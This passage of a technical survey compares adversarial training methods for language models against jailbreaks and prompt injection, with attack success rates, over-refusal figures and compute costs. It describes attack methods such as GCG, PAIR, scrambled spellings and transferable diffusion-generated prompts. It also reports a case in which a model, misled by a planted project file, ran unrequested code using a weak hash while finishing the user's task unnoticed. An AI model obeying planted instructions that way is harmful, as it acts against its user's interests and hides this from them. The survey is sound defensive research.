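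The perturbations mattered just as much. When every batch used paraphrases, adding perturbations cut the worst-case rate from 77.5% to 12.5%. Adding them also cut GCG's success rate from 55% to 2.5%, although neither version was trained on GCG prompts.

A simpler combination, DualAT, trains on unperturbed paraphrases in some batches and on perturbed original requests in the others, whereas MixAT perturbs the paraphrases themselves. With paraphrases in a fifth of the batches, the worst-case rate on Zephyr was 72.5% for DualAT and 20% for MixAT. With paraphrases in half the batches, the rates were 22.5% and 15%, a difference of only three requests. DualAT did slightly better at one setting, but MixAT was usually more robust, especially when there were few paraphrases.

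MixAT also worked on larger models. Its worst-case rate was 15% on Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights, compared with 92.5% for CAT, and 7.5% on the version with 32 billion, compared with 82.5% for CAT. It was less effective on Mistral, where its worst-case rate was 52.5% and GCG alone succeeded on 40% of requests.

GCG was the main remaining weakness on several models, so Dékány and colleagues used GCG prompts for a tenth of the training examples and also perturbed the prompts' embeddings. They ran the token search for 100 steps, compared with 500 in the test attack. On Llama 3, GCG's success rate fell from 22.5% to 2.5% and the worst-case rate fell from 25% to 15%. Adding these prompts made training take several times as long.

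Reweighting the examples takes less computation. Zhang and colleagues added WARDEN, which gives more weight to difficult examples, to their own run of MixAT on Llama 3. The average success rate of four attacks fell from 3.1% (five of 160 attempts) to 1.25% (two of 160). Their tests included GCG and AutoDAN, but not PAP, TAP or PAIR.

### Outdated examples and refusals

In another experiment, Dékány and colleagues generated all the training attacks once, against the original model. The worst-case rate rose from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3 and from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr.

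These static examples included both the text and the embedding perturbations. The paraphrases should go out of date slowly because a separate language model writes them. The perturbations are computed from the gradients of one set of weights, so they may account for most of the loss. A test that kept the paraphrases fixed but refreshed the perturbations would separate the two effects.

(The text and tables of the MixAT paper differ slightly. For static examples on Llama 3, the table gives 55%. For ordinary MixAT on Zephyr, it gives 15%, while the text gives 12.5%. Each difference is one request out of 40. The lower Zephyr figure matches a separate test without direct requests and human-written prompts, so the choice of attacks may explain it.)

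MixAT made the model more robust, but also made it refuse many more harmless requests. On the 250 harmless requests in XSTest, which are designed to detect over-refusal, the original Llama 3 complied with 98% and the MixAT version with 40%. Embedding perturbations probably caused most of this drop, since compliance was 48.4% after training on them alone (CAT) and 84.4% after training on paraphrases alone. Adding GCG prompts to MixAT raised compliance from 40% to 47.6%.

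Compliance also varied widely between training runs. Three runs of MixAT on Zephyr with different random seeds produced models that complied with 62.8%, 74% and 88.4% of XSTest requests, while the worst-case rate was 12.5% each time. A developer could therefore train several versions and keep the one that refuses least, although this multiplies the compute needed for training.

A developer can also strengthen or weaken the effect of MixAT after training. Like CAT, MixAT trains only small matrices added to the model, and the developer can multiply these by a constant. With constants between 0.5 and 1, Zephyr kept good robustness and lost little general ability. Above 1, it began to refuse too much.

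The robustness results are noisy as well, particularly for models that attacks break about half the time. Dékány and colleagues ran the attacks three times on one CAT version of Zephyr and got worst-case attack success rates of 70%, 40% and 55%. The rates for MixAT were 12.5%, 17.5% and 15%, so the gap between the methods was larger than this variation. The gap remained in a larger test of 240 requests, where the rate was 56.2% for CAT and 6.7% for MixAT, but that test left out GCG because it would have taken six days per model.

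The main tests stored each weight in four bits to save memory. When Dékány and colleagues trained and tested Zephyr without this compression, the worst-case rate was 22.5% for MixAT and 90% for CAT. Compression may therefore make both methods look somewhat more robust than they would be at full precision.

### Missing prompts and weak perturbations

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, explain why stronger perturbations do not make up for missing text. Ideally, training would minimise

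R = E over (x, y) from q of [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

where q is the distribution of prompts x and harmful answers y that occur in natural language, and L is the loss on the perturbed prompt. Actual training departs from this goal in two ways. It replaces q with a limited set of prompts, and it replaces the maximum with the worst perturbation that a short search can find.

Suppose people commonly phrase a harmful request in ten ways, and the training data contains two of them. A perfect inner loop would make the model robust around those two, but the model might still comply with the other eight. If the data contained all ten but the inner loop were weak, the model would refuse each as written and could still comply when an attacker scrambled a few letters. Hu and colleagues argue that research has concentrated on the inner loop and neglected the missing prompts. As evidence, they point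 to models that refuse an elaborate attack but comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or translates it into another language.

Hu and colleagues' method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), generates the missing prompts with a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model learns to continue a text from its beginning, but a diffusion language model learns the probability of prompt and answer together, so it can also generate a prompt to fit a given answer. They fix the start of a harmful answer and have the model fill in a prompt that would naturally come before it.

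DAT generates 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours, tries them on the model to be trained and keeps the 16 most effective for each behaviour, leaving 1,600 training prompts from 100,000 candidates. This happens once, before training, but every candidate still needs a response from the target model and a score from a judge. During training, DAT perturbs the embeddings of the selected prompts as CAT does, with fresh perturbations for each update. For Llama 3, it takes 20 gradient steps and sets the radius so high that only the number of steps limits the perturbation.

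Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error from using generated prompts. If R_diff is the loss averaged over the diffusion model's prompts, then

|R − R_diff| ≤ 2Mτ

Here M is the largest absolute value the loss can take, and τ is the average total variation distance between the distributions of real and generated prompts for the same answer. This distance is the most that the probability of any set of prompts can differ between the two distributions. With M = 5 and τ = 0.1, the two losses differ by at most 1.

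The case for the method rests on the experiments because the bound has three limitations. First, it is useful only if τ is small, and Hu and colleagues do not estimate τ. With τ = 1, the bound is 2M, which holds for any two distributions. Second, the proof needs a bounded loss. They note that clipping would ensure this, but their training removes the cut-offs that CAT uses. Third, the bound applies to the full distribution of generated prompts, while training uses 16 per behaviour.

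### How much the varied prompts add

The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3 on 100 harmful behaviours from the JailbreakBench benchmark. Best-of-N tries 1,000 randomly altered versions of a request, with letters scrambled within words, capitals changed and some characters replaced. The repeated direct attack sends the unchanged request 1,000 times and succeeds if any response is harmful. The diffusion attack tries 1,024 prompts generated the same way as DAT's training prompts.

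| Attack | Original model | CAT | MixAT with GCG prompts | Varied prompts alone | DAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 39% | 4% | 4% | 20% | 8% |
| PAIR | 30% | 13% | 3% | 13% | 8% |
| Best-of-N | 99% | 0% | 2% | 88% | 0% |
| Repeated direct request | 33% | 0% | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| Diffusion prompts | 98% | 88% | 77% | 23% | 32% |
| At least one attack | 100% | 88% | 77% | 88% | 36% |

CAT and training on the varied prompts without perturbations had the same worst-case rate, but they failed against different attacks. CAT stopped Best-of-N completely but hardly affected the diffusion attack. Training on the varied prompts greatly reduced the diffusion attack's success but left the model vulnerable to Best-of-N's random spelling changes. As with MixAT, only combining the two methods protected the model against both attacks.

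CAT's retained share on the worst-case measure is 100%, because both methods reduced the rate by 12 percentage points. On the diffusion prompts alone, its retained share is 13%. In a study that omitted the diffusion attack, CAT would have looked almost as good as the combination.

DAT's advantage comes almost entirely from the diffusion prompts, which are generated by the same method as its training data. Without them, CAT's worst-case rate is between 13%, its highest rate for a single attack, and 17%, the sum of its rates for the remaining attacks. For DAT, the range is 8% to 18%. These ranges overlap, so the remaining attacks don't clearly show that DAT is more robust than CAT. A test with a different source of varied prompts would be more convincing.

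The diffusion prompts still exploit a real weakness. Hu and colleagues generated prompts against the original Llama 3 and tried them on five other models, including two with other safety defences. The diffusion prompts succeeded far more often than GCG or Best-of-N prompts made against the same model. An attacker could use them without access to the target model's weights.

The combination did even better on Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights, where its worst-case rate was 18%, compared with 93% for CAT and 75% for MixAT with GCG prompts. Llama 3 trained with the combination complied with 46.4% of the harmless XSTest requests, the same share as with CAT, so the added text caused no further refusals there. The original model complied with only 66% in this study but 98% in Dékány and colleagues' tests, so the two studies' compliance figures are not directly comparable.

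The two studies also differ on how vulnerable CAT is to readable rewrites. PAIR succeeded on 70% of requests against CAT-trained Llama 3 in Dékány and colleagues' tests and on 13% in Hu and colleagues'. Against the original model, it succeeded on 67.5% and 30%, respectively. Dékány and colleagues gave PAIR up to 60 attempts per request, while Hu and colleagues gave it 20, so a low success rate may mean that the search was short. The attacking models, test requests and versions of CAT also differed.

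### The number and quality of the prompts

Training on more varied prompts made Llama 3 more robust to the diffusion attack. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of prompts per behaviour from one to 16, the attack's success rate fell from 54% to 22%, while compliance with harmless requests stayed around 40%.

The prompts also had to be effective. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 candidates for each behaviour, the diffusion attack succeeded 61% of the time. Training on one effective prompt per behaviour gave better protection than training on 16 ineffective ones. A developer therefore still has to try each candidate on the model, which requires some of the computation that a text search would.

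Hu and colleagues suggest that MixAT remains vulnerable to the diffusion prompts because it trains on attacks specific to one model, such as GCG. This explains at most part of the result, because only a tenth of the examples in that version of MixAT come from GCG. A separate language model writes the paraphrases, and it doesn't search for weaknesses in the model being trained. Another possible explanation is that the 40 persuasion strategies produce a narrower range of prompts than the diffusion model does.

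### A negative result for prompt injection

Gong and colleagues trace the brittleness of earlier prompt injection defences to their training examples, which used fixed templates to plant instructions in documents. Asokan (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, says such training rarely generalises beyond its narrow range of attack strategies, and that defences that keep attack success near zero on fixed tests collapse when the attacker can adapt to them.

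Chen and colleagues wanted to generate stronger examples without much computation, and first tried embedding perturbations on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. They inserted ten extra embeddings into each planted instruction, starting from common words such as "the" and "of". The inner loop adjusted these embeddings for five or ten steps to make the model more likely to obey the instruction. They then trained the model to prefer the answer to the user's own request.

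The table compares six versions against training on fixed text alone. Attack success is the share of 9,160 test examples on which at least one of six fixed templates worked. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

| Position of the added embeddings | Steps | Attack success | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed text alone) | – | 1.8% | 46.7% | 84.4% |
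| Scattered through the instruction | 5 | 7.0% | 45.3% | 82.6% |
| Scattered through the instruction | 10 | 4.4% | 40.4% | 79.8% |
| Between sentences | 5 | 3.3% | 45.2% | 83.0% |
| Between sentences | 10 | 2.2% | 25.9% | 69.7% |
| End of the instruction | 5 | 4.4% | 46.7% | 83.5% |
| End of the instruction | 10 | 2.2% | 38.9% | 80.4% |

None of the six versions improved on fixed text. Ten steps gave lower attack success than five in every position, but also damaged general ability more. In the worst case, the model lost almost half its MMLU-Pro score.

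This is weak evidence against embedding-level training in general. Chen and colleagues tried six settings on one model, and their perturbation differs from CAT's. CAT shifts the embeddings of every token in the request, while they changed only the ten added embeddings and left those of the planted instruction unchanged. They also trained with DPO, a standard preference loss that they later replaced with a more effective one.

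A more serious limitation is that they tested these six models only on fixed attacks. They also tested their other models on adaptive attacks, which search for an instruction that works against the particular model. Results on the fixed test are a very poor guide to results on the adaptive ones. Fixed attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time against the model trained on fixed text, but an adaptive genetic search with up to 800 attempts succeeded on 89.1% of examples.

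Text-level adversarial training with the same loss also looked slightly worse than fixed text on the fixed test, at 2.3%, but it reduced the genetic search's success rate from 89.1% to 29.2%. Chen and colleagues would have rejected the text search too by the standard they applied to the embedding perturbations. The experiment cannot show whether embedding-level training would have helped against adaptive attacks.

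The retained share has the same problem. The undefended model's success rate on the fixed test was 98.1%, so the six versions keep between 95% and 100% of the reduction from text-level training. But training on fixed text alone reduces the rate even more, and all six versions also used that text in training, so the retained share is almost no evidence of what the perturbations contribute.

### Searching for planted instructions

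For the rest of their experiments, Chen and colleagues generated training examples with a version of PAIR adapted to prompt injection. For each example, eight parallel searches each try 30 planted instructions. After each round, a judge model scores the responses from 1 to 10 and gives the attacking model suggestions for improvement. Training uses the highest-scoring of the 240 attempts.

With 19,157 training examples, the search needs about 4.6 million responses from the model being trained. Chen and colleagues made this feasible by processing all the examples in a batch at the same time. The run took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours. These figures exclude computation for the attacking model and the judge, which ran on a commercial service.

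They also changed the loss. Let x be the clean document with the user's request, x̂ the same input with a planted instruction, y the answer to the user and ŷ the answer to the planted instruction. SecPO minimises −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)) and

m = β · log [p(y | x̂) / p₀(y | x)] − β · log [p(ŷ | x̂) / p₀(ŷ | x)]

Here p is the model in training, p₀ is the original model and β is 0.1. DPO uses the same formula but gives the original model the attacked input x̂. DPO therefore compares the model in training with an original model that the attack has already succeeded against, while SecPO compares it with the original model's behaviour on a clean document. Like SecPO, CAPO, described in the previous section, gives the original model the unattacked input.

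Suppose the original model gives the user's answer a log probability of −20 on the clean document and −60 under attack, and gives the planted answer −80 on the clean document and −20 under attack. After some training, the new model gives the user's answer −30 and the planted answer −70 under attack. For DPO, m = 0.1 × (30 + 50) = 8. An example's influence on the next update is proportional to σ(−m), which is now 0.0003, so DPO has almost stopped learning from this example. For SecPO, m = 0.1 × (−10 − 10) = −2 and σ(−m) is 0.88, so training on the example continues, because the planted answer is still more likely than it was for the original model on the clean document.

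The table shows success rates under three adaptive attacks that Chen and colleagues did not use in training. The genetic search and TAP had up to 800 attempts per example, while PISmith, which trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, had ten.

| Training of Llama 3.1 | Genetic search | TAP | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text, DPO loss | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| Text search, DPO loss | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
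| Text search, SecPO loss | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |

The text search brought most of the improvement, and the new loss more than halved the remaining vulnerability. The final model averaged 47.5% on six tests of ability, compared with 46.9% for the undefended model. This is a better trade-off than MixAT or DAT achieved against harmful requests, but the tasks differ. A model defending against prompt injection only has to ignore instructions in a marked part of the input, so it can keep answering the user.

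### Stored attacks that still work on another model

Chen and colleagues reused the planted instructions from the search to train Qwen3.6, a model with 27 billion weights, without generating new attacks. Training took 7 hours on 8 H200 GPUs, or 56 GPU-hours. The genetic search succeeded on 13.3% of examples against the model trained with the SecPO loss, compared with 93.7% against the model trained on fixed text with DPO. TAP succeeded on 12.5% compared with 90.1%, and PISmith on 1.8% compared with 94.0%.

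The protection carried over to agents that use tools, even though none of the training examples involved tools. In AgentDojo, a test in which the model handles tasks such as travel bookings and office work, the adaptive genetic search succeeded on 8.8% of 80 cases, compared with 78.8% after training on fixed text.

Those comparisons change both the examples and the loss. With DPO and the stored examples, the genetic search had a 60.9% success rate, so the loss accounts for a large part of the gain on Qwen3.6. Chen and colleagues also isolated the benefit of stronger text by changing only the examples in SecOPD, a separate training method. The genetic search's success rate fell from 86.7% with SecOPD's original examples to 34.4% with the stored ones.

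This success contrasts with the poor results for static examples earlier in the report. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues generated the stored attacks throughout the smaller model's training, so the later attacks had to work against a model that had already learned to resist the earlier ones. The static version of MixAT has no such attacks because its examples were all generated against an undefended model.

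Text examples may also stay useful longer than embedding perturbations as a model changes. A planted instruction in plain language can exploit a weakness that many models share, as the diffusion prompts did, while an embedding perturbation depends on the model's exact weights. Developers could then store the text and refresh only the perturbations, as DAT does. However, no one ran a fresh text search against Qwen3.6, so it is unclear how much robustness was lost by using stored examples.

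Asokan's method, RETA, also relies on varied text. A simulated attacker generates the training examples and is rewarded for using different strategies. Each of six adaptive attacks then succeeded less than 10% of the time, with averages of 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models tested. RETA also trains the model to base its decisions on the user's task, so varied examples are not the only possible cause of the low success rates.

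Some attacks still succeeded after training on searched text. Chen and colleagues examined 140 that worked against Qwen3.6 in a large set of agent tasks. Many presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's own task. In one case, the model read in a project file that the tests would pass only if it wrote and ran extra code that used a weak hash function, and it did so while completing the repair the user had asked for. In 75 of the 140 cases, the model also finished the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

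## Comparing costs and benefits across studies

CAT, the embedding-level method for chat models, needs less computation than R2D2, which trains on a pool of token-search prompts. The reduction ranges from tenfold to more than a thousandfold, depending on the unit and whose measurements one uses.

### The saving in passes, hours and dollars

Xhonneux and colleagues counted the passes for each method and timed one update on a single A100 processor.

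| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes to attack one example | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Harmful requests per update | 32 | 8 | 64 |
| Updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Passes in the whole run | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Seconds per update | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The saving for one adversarial example is 2,570/20, or 128.5-fold. Xhonneux and colleagues report a 299-fold saving for the whole run, dividing R2D2's total by CAPO's. Dividing by CAT's total instead gives 708, because only an eighth of CAT's training examples need an attack. The time per update differs by a factor of 490. Multiplying by the number of updates gives 871 hours for R2D2 and 42 minutes for CAT, a ratio of about 1,260.

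In *MIXAT*, Dékány and colleagues estimated the price of complete training runs for Zephyr. They took the figure for R2D2 from its original paper and measured the others. Their prices imply hourly rates of $1.50 for an A100 and about $5 for the newer H200.

| Method | Processor-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 128 (A100) | $192.0 |
| CAT | 13.3 (A100) | $20.0 |
| Paraphrases alone | 5.7 (A100) | $8.9 |
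| MixAT | 8.0 (A100) | $11.2 |
| MixAT | 2.1 (H200) | $10.6 |
| MixAT with GCG prompts | 16.0 (H200) | $80.2 |

Here R2D2 takes only 9.6 times as long as CAT. Hours on different processors are not directly comparable, though. For example, R2D2 takes eight times as many processor-hours as MixAT with GCG prompts but costs only 2.4 times as much.

### Why the two estimates disagree

The two ratios of R2D2's time to CAT's, 1,260 and 9.6, differ by a factor of about 131. R2D2's time is 6.8 times as long in the comparison with the higher ratio (871 hours against 128), while CAT's is 19 times as long in the comparison with the lower ratio (13.3 hours against 42 minutes).

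Part of the disagreement over R2D2 comes from its settings. Xhonneux and colleagues assumed 2,000 updates with 32 attacked prompts each, based on the published code. Mazeika and colleagues describe a run of 500 updates with eight prompts each, which needs a sixteenth as many attacks. With those settings and the same 224 ordinary conversations per update, the count becomes

(224 + 2 × 8 + 8 × 5 × 513) × 500 + (224 + 2 × 8 + 8 × 5) × 500 = 10,520,000

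The first product is the number of forward passes and the second is the number of backward passes. By this measure, R2D2 takes 45 times as many passes as CAT and 19 times as many as CAPO.

The reported training time also fits the smaller run better. Xhonneux and colleagues' timing works out to 9.8 seconds per step of the token search (1,567.8 seconds divided by 32 × 5 steps). Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes for a full search, or 2.4 seconds per step if it had the usual 500 steps. The table shows both settings at both speeds.

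| Assumed settings | At 9.8 seconds per step | At 2.4 seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| 500 updates, 8 prompts each | 54 A100-hours | 13 A100-hours |
| 2,000 updates, 32 prompts each | 871 A100-hours | 213 A100-hours |

The published run took 128 A100-hours, less than either estimate for the larger settings. With the smaller settings, the search would leave at least 74 hours for updating the weights and coordinating eight processors. That is a lot of time for those tasks, so the smaller settings don't match the run exactly, but 165 million is probably an overestimate of the number of passes it used.

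The larger disagreement concerns CAT. Dékány and colleagues' run made 760 updates in 6 hours 40 minutes on two A100s, or 63 processor-seconds per update, compared with the 3.2 reported by Xhonneux and colleagues. Model size cannot explain the difference, because Zephyr is a further-trained version of Mistral, the model Xhonneux and colleagues timed. Both groups also stored the weights in four bits and trained only small added matrices. The 3.2 seconds may not cover a full update, since Xhonneux and colleagues give the same time for CAPO, although a CAPO update takes about five times as many passes as a CAT update.

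The tenfold saving is the better guide for a developer budgeting a training run, because it is based on the time of complete runs. It also reflects differences in software and hardware that are unrelated to the choice between text and embeddings.

MixAT allows a cleaner comparison, since the versions with and without token search share the same code, processor and number of updates. On Zephyr, using GCG prompts for a tenth of the examples raised the training time from 2 hours 5 minutes to 16 hours, or 7.7-fold. The cost rose 7.7-fold on Llama 3 and eightfold on Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights. (One passage in the paper gives a fivefold increase, which does not match its cost table.)

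The GCG prompts therefore account for about 87% of the training time. If time grows in proportion to the number of searches, using GCG for every example would take

2.1 + 10 × 13.9 ≈ 141 hours

or about 68 times as long as ordinary MixAT. This is an extrapolation, but it shows why Dékány and colleagues considered even the eightfold increase too large in practice.

### What share of the robustness CAT keeps

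Dékány and colleagues tested R2D2 and two versions of CAT on Zephyr. CAT's developers had published one version, and Dékány's team trained the other with the public code. The table shows attack success rates on 40 harmful requests. PAP also generated the paraphrases for text-level training. The last row gives the share of harmless XSTest requests each model answered.

| | Original | R2D2 | Paraphrases alone | CAT, published | CAT, retrained | MixAT with GCG prompts |
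|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 85% | 0% | 55% | 5% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| PAP | 87.5% | 65% | 2.5% | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| At least one of seven attacks | 100% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 70% | 67.5% | 7.5% |
| Harmless requests answered | 98.8% | 33.6% | 94.0% | 50.8% | 50.0% | 56.4% |

Against GCG, the natural text-level comparison is R2D2, which trains on GCG prompts. CAT's retained share is

published: (85 − 5) / (85 − 0) = 94%

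retrained: (85 − 12.5) / (85 − 0) = 85%

Against PAP, the comparison is training on paraphrases:

published: (87.5 − 40) / (87.5 − 2.5) = 56%

retrained: (87.5 − 25) / (87.5 − 2.5) = 74%

These comparisons favor the text-level methods because each is tested against the attack it trained on. CAT did better than each of them against the other attack. The published version achieved 211% of R2D2's reduction against PAP and 267% of the paraphrase-trained model's reduction against GCG.

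When the attacker could try all seven attacks, neither text-level method did as well as CAT, so the more useful comparison is with the best mixed method:

published: (100 − 70) / (100 − 7.5) = 32%

retrained: (100 − 67.5) / (100 − 7.5) = 35%

These last two figures show that CAT alone achieves about a third of the reduction that combining text and perturbations can achieve. They are not strictly retained shares, because MixAT also perturbs embeddings.

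GCG succeeded on two of the 40 requests against the published CAT model, so a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 1% to 17%. If the other rates are held fixed, the retained share could be anywhere from 81% to 98%. For PAP, the same calculation gives 38% to 72%. Uncertainty in the other rates would widen both ranges.

CAT answered more harmless requests than R2D2 but far fewer than the model trained on paraphrases, whose share of harmless requests answered fell by only about five percentage points. Ordinary MixAT answered 74% of harmless requests and had a worst-case attack success rate of 15%. MixAT with GCG prompts had half that attack success rate, a difference of three requests, but answered only 56.4% of harmless requests. This share varied widely between training runs of MixAT, so the GCG prompts may not have caused the drop.

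### Conflicting results for PAIR

Studies disagree on whether R2D2 or CAT protects better against PAIR. The table gives PAIR's success rates on Zephyr. The CAT results are for the published version.

| Study and requests | Original | R2D2 | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues, standard HarmBench requests | 70% | 57.5% | not tested |
| Xhonneux and colleagues, 40 HarmBench requests | 87.5% | 60% | 10% |
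| Dékány and colleagues, 40 HarmBench requests | 97.5% | 7.5% | 42.5% |
| Dékány and colleagues, 40 harmful XSTest requests | 90% | 87.5% | 0% |

CAT's retained share relative to R2D2 is 77.5/27.5, or 282%, in the second row and 55/90, or 61%, in the third. (The text of Xhonneux and colleagues' paper gives R2D2's rate as 40%, not the 60% in their results table. Using 40% would lower the 282% to 163% but leave the order unchanged.) The 3,600% share in the last row is meaningless because R2D2 stopped only one more request than the original model.

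Random variation explains some of the difference. When Dékány and colleagues ran PAIR three times against the same CAT model, it succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of the requests. With R2D2's rate fixed at 7.5%, these runs would give retained shares of 61%, 89% and 103%. But R2D2's two rates, 60% and 7.5%, differ by 21 requests out of 40, which is far too many to be chance.

Differences in set-up could explain why the results differ. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which introduces a software toolbox for testing attacks and defences, warns that small errors such as an incorrect chat template can make results diverge. The groups also use different judge models, and Dékány and colleagues compress models to four bits by default.

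The 7.5% rate is an outlier, since the other three tests of R2D2 gave rates between 57.5% and 87.5%. TAP shows the same pattern, succeeding against R2D2 on 76.5% of requests in Mazeika and colleagues' tests and on 15% in Dékány and colleagues'. Overall, the evidence favours CAT as a defence against PAIR. R2D2's failure on the XSTest requests would also fit Xhonneux and colleagues' observation that R2D2 had learned to refuse the wording typical of HarmBench.

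### Tuning, testing and small budgets

The compute used for one successful training run leaves out the runs needed to find good settings. Xhonneux and colleagues' experiments took at least 1,904 GPU-hours, about 143 times the 13.3 hours that Dékány and colleagues needed to train CAT once. That total covers five models, several comparison experiments and the attacks used for testing, so not all of it was tuning. Xhonneux and colleagues still expected a more thorough search for settings to give considerably better results.

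A method with a low cost per run can be expensive to tune. Latent adversarial training cost Dékány and colleagues only $8.3 per run on Zephyr, but they could not find settings that made the model both robust and useful. One version still had a worst-case attack success rate of 97.5%. Another reduced it to 52.5%, but its MMLU score fell from 56.2% to 22.9%, slightly below random guessing. For Llama 3, the published latent-trained model had a worst-case rate of 40%, while the one they trained with the public code had a rate of 67.5%.

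Testing can take longer than training. Dékány and colleagues left out a GCG test on 240 requests that would have taken 144 hours on one A100 for each model, longer than R2D2's entire training run and almost 11 times as long as CAT's. Even a test on 40 requests would take about 24 hours. Embedding-level training avoids searching for adversarial text during training, but developers still need that search to measure robustness against text attacks.

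Even a few extra passes can matter to a team with little hardware. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to a competition in which models judge whether an argument is logically valid, regardless of whether its conclusion sounds plausible. The team trained on older processors with 16 GB of memory. On a test with irrelevant statements added to the arguments, a small model scored 57.53 when trained with FreeLB and 45.03 after otherwise identical training without it.

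A different training penalty, which keeps the model's answers consistent between simple and complex wordings, also scored 57.53. When Shaikh and colleagues moved to a larger model, they dropped FreeLB because it needs several passes per input. The larger model scored a perfect 100 with the consistency penalty, but this does not show that FreeLB would have done worse.

The scoring exaggerates these differences. The reported accuracies imply a test of about 190 arguments, and a single wrong verdict lowers the score from 100 to 57.53. FreeLB's gain of 12.5 points corresponds to three more correct verdicts. The alternative could also require a lot of computation. In the version with 12 languages, the consistency penalty took 24 forward passes per example, and the team had to train on only about 4% of its data. The competition measured logical reasoning rather than resistance to an attacker, so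 it is relevant here only to the computation required.

### More computation for the defender and the attacker

A single training run also gives little evidence of how much robustness a developer would gain by using more computation. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) varied the number of adversarial training rounds and the number of attack steps. Attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's computation, for both adversarially trained and undefended models. At the model sizes studied, the attacker gained more from extra computation than the defender did, so attack success rose when both doubled their computation.

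On a graph with logarithmic axes, the attacker's computation A needed for a fixed success rate rises with the defender's computation D along a line with a slope s below 1:

A ∝ D^s

As an illustration, if the slope s were 0.5, a defender who used four times as much compute would force the attacker to use only twice as much. If embedding-level training reduced the compute needed tenfold, and the defender used all the savings for more training, the attacker would need about 3.2 times as much compute, assuming the same relation holds for embedding-level training.

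Larger models reduced the attacker's advantage. They needed fewer adversarial examples to become robust but more computation overall, and they were often more robust to kinds of attack not included in their training. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. Mazeika and colleagues likewise found no link between size and robustness within six families of chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

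An attack success rate does not show how much computation the attacker used. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) proposes, as Jain and colleagues did, measuring robustness by that computation, much as cryptographers rate a cipher by the work needed to break it. The paper counts arithmetic operations, about 2NL for a forward pass through a model with N weights on a text of L tokens, and about twice as many for a backward pass. The total covers every model the attacker runs, including those that rewrite prompts or judge responses. The paper then plots the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded against the average computation per request, and reads off the point where the share reaches 50%.

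The table gives this point for two sizes of Qwen2.5, in trillions of operations. The template attack disguises the request with one of eight fixed templates.

| Attack | 0.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 399.7 |
| PAIR | 15.5 | 38.9 |
| Templates | 8.2 | 22.8 |

GCG needed 20 times as much computation to attack the larger model, while the other two attacks needed less than three times as much. Much of the increase for GCG comes from the model's size. The larger model has 14 times as many weights, so each pass takes about 14 times as many operations, even if the model is no harder to fool.

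Safety training can also increase the computation one attack needs and reduce what another needs. After a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights underwent safety-focused reinforcement learning, PAIR needed 43% more computation to reach the 50% point. GCG reached that point against the safety-trained model but had not done so against the original.

None of the ten models in the study by Ehghaghi and colleagues was trained with R2D2, CAT or MixAT. The researchers also allowed only ten steps per attack, and their version of GCG tested 128 candidates per step. That is 1,280 candidates, compared with 256,000 in a standard 500-step search, so a model that withstood GCG here might fail under a full search.

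CAT's results would look less favorable if comparisons included the attacker's computation. CAT keeps most of R2D2's protection against GCG, an attack that needed about ten times as much computation as PAIR on the larger Qwen2.5 model. It protects less well against readable rewrites, which an attacker can find with far less computation.

Attackers can also reuse prompts made against one model to attack another. When Dékány and colleagues used PAIR prompts to attack CAT-trained Zephyr, those made against that model succeeded on 55% of requests and those made against the original Zephyr on only 15%, so an attacker gains a lot from running a new search. But prompts made against CAT-trained Zephyr succeeded on 45% of requests against CAT-trained Llama 3, while those made against the original Zephyr succeeded on 17.5%. Models trained with CAT may share weaknesses, which would let an attacker reuse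 prompts from one search against several of them.
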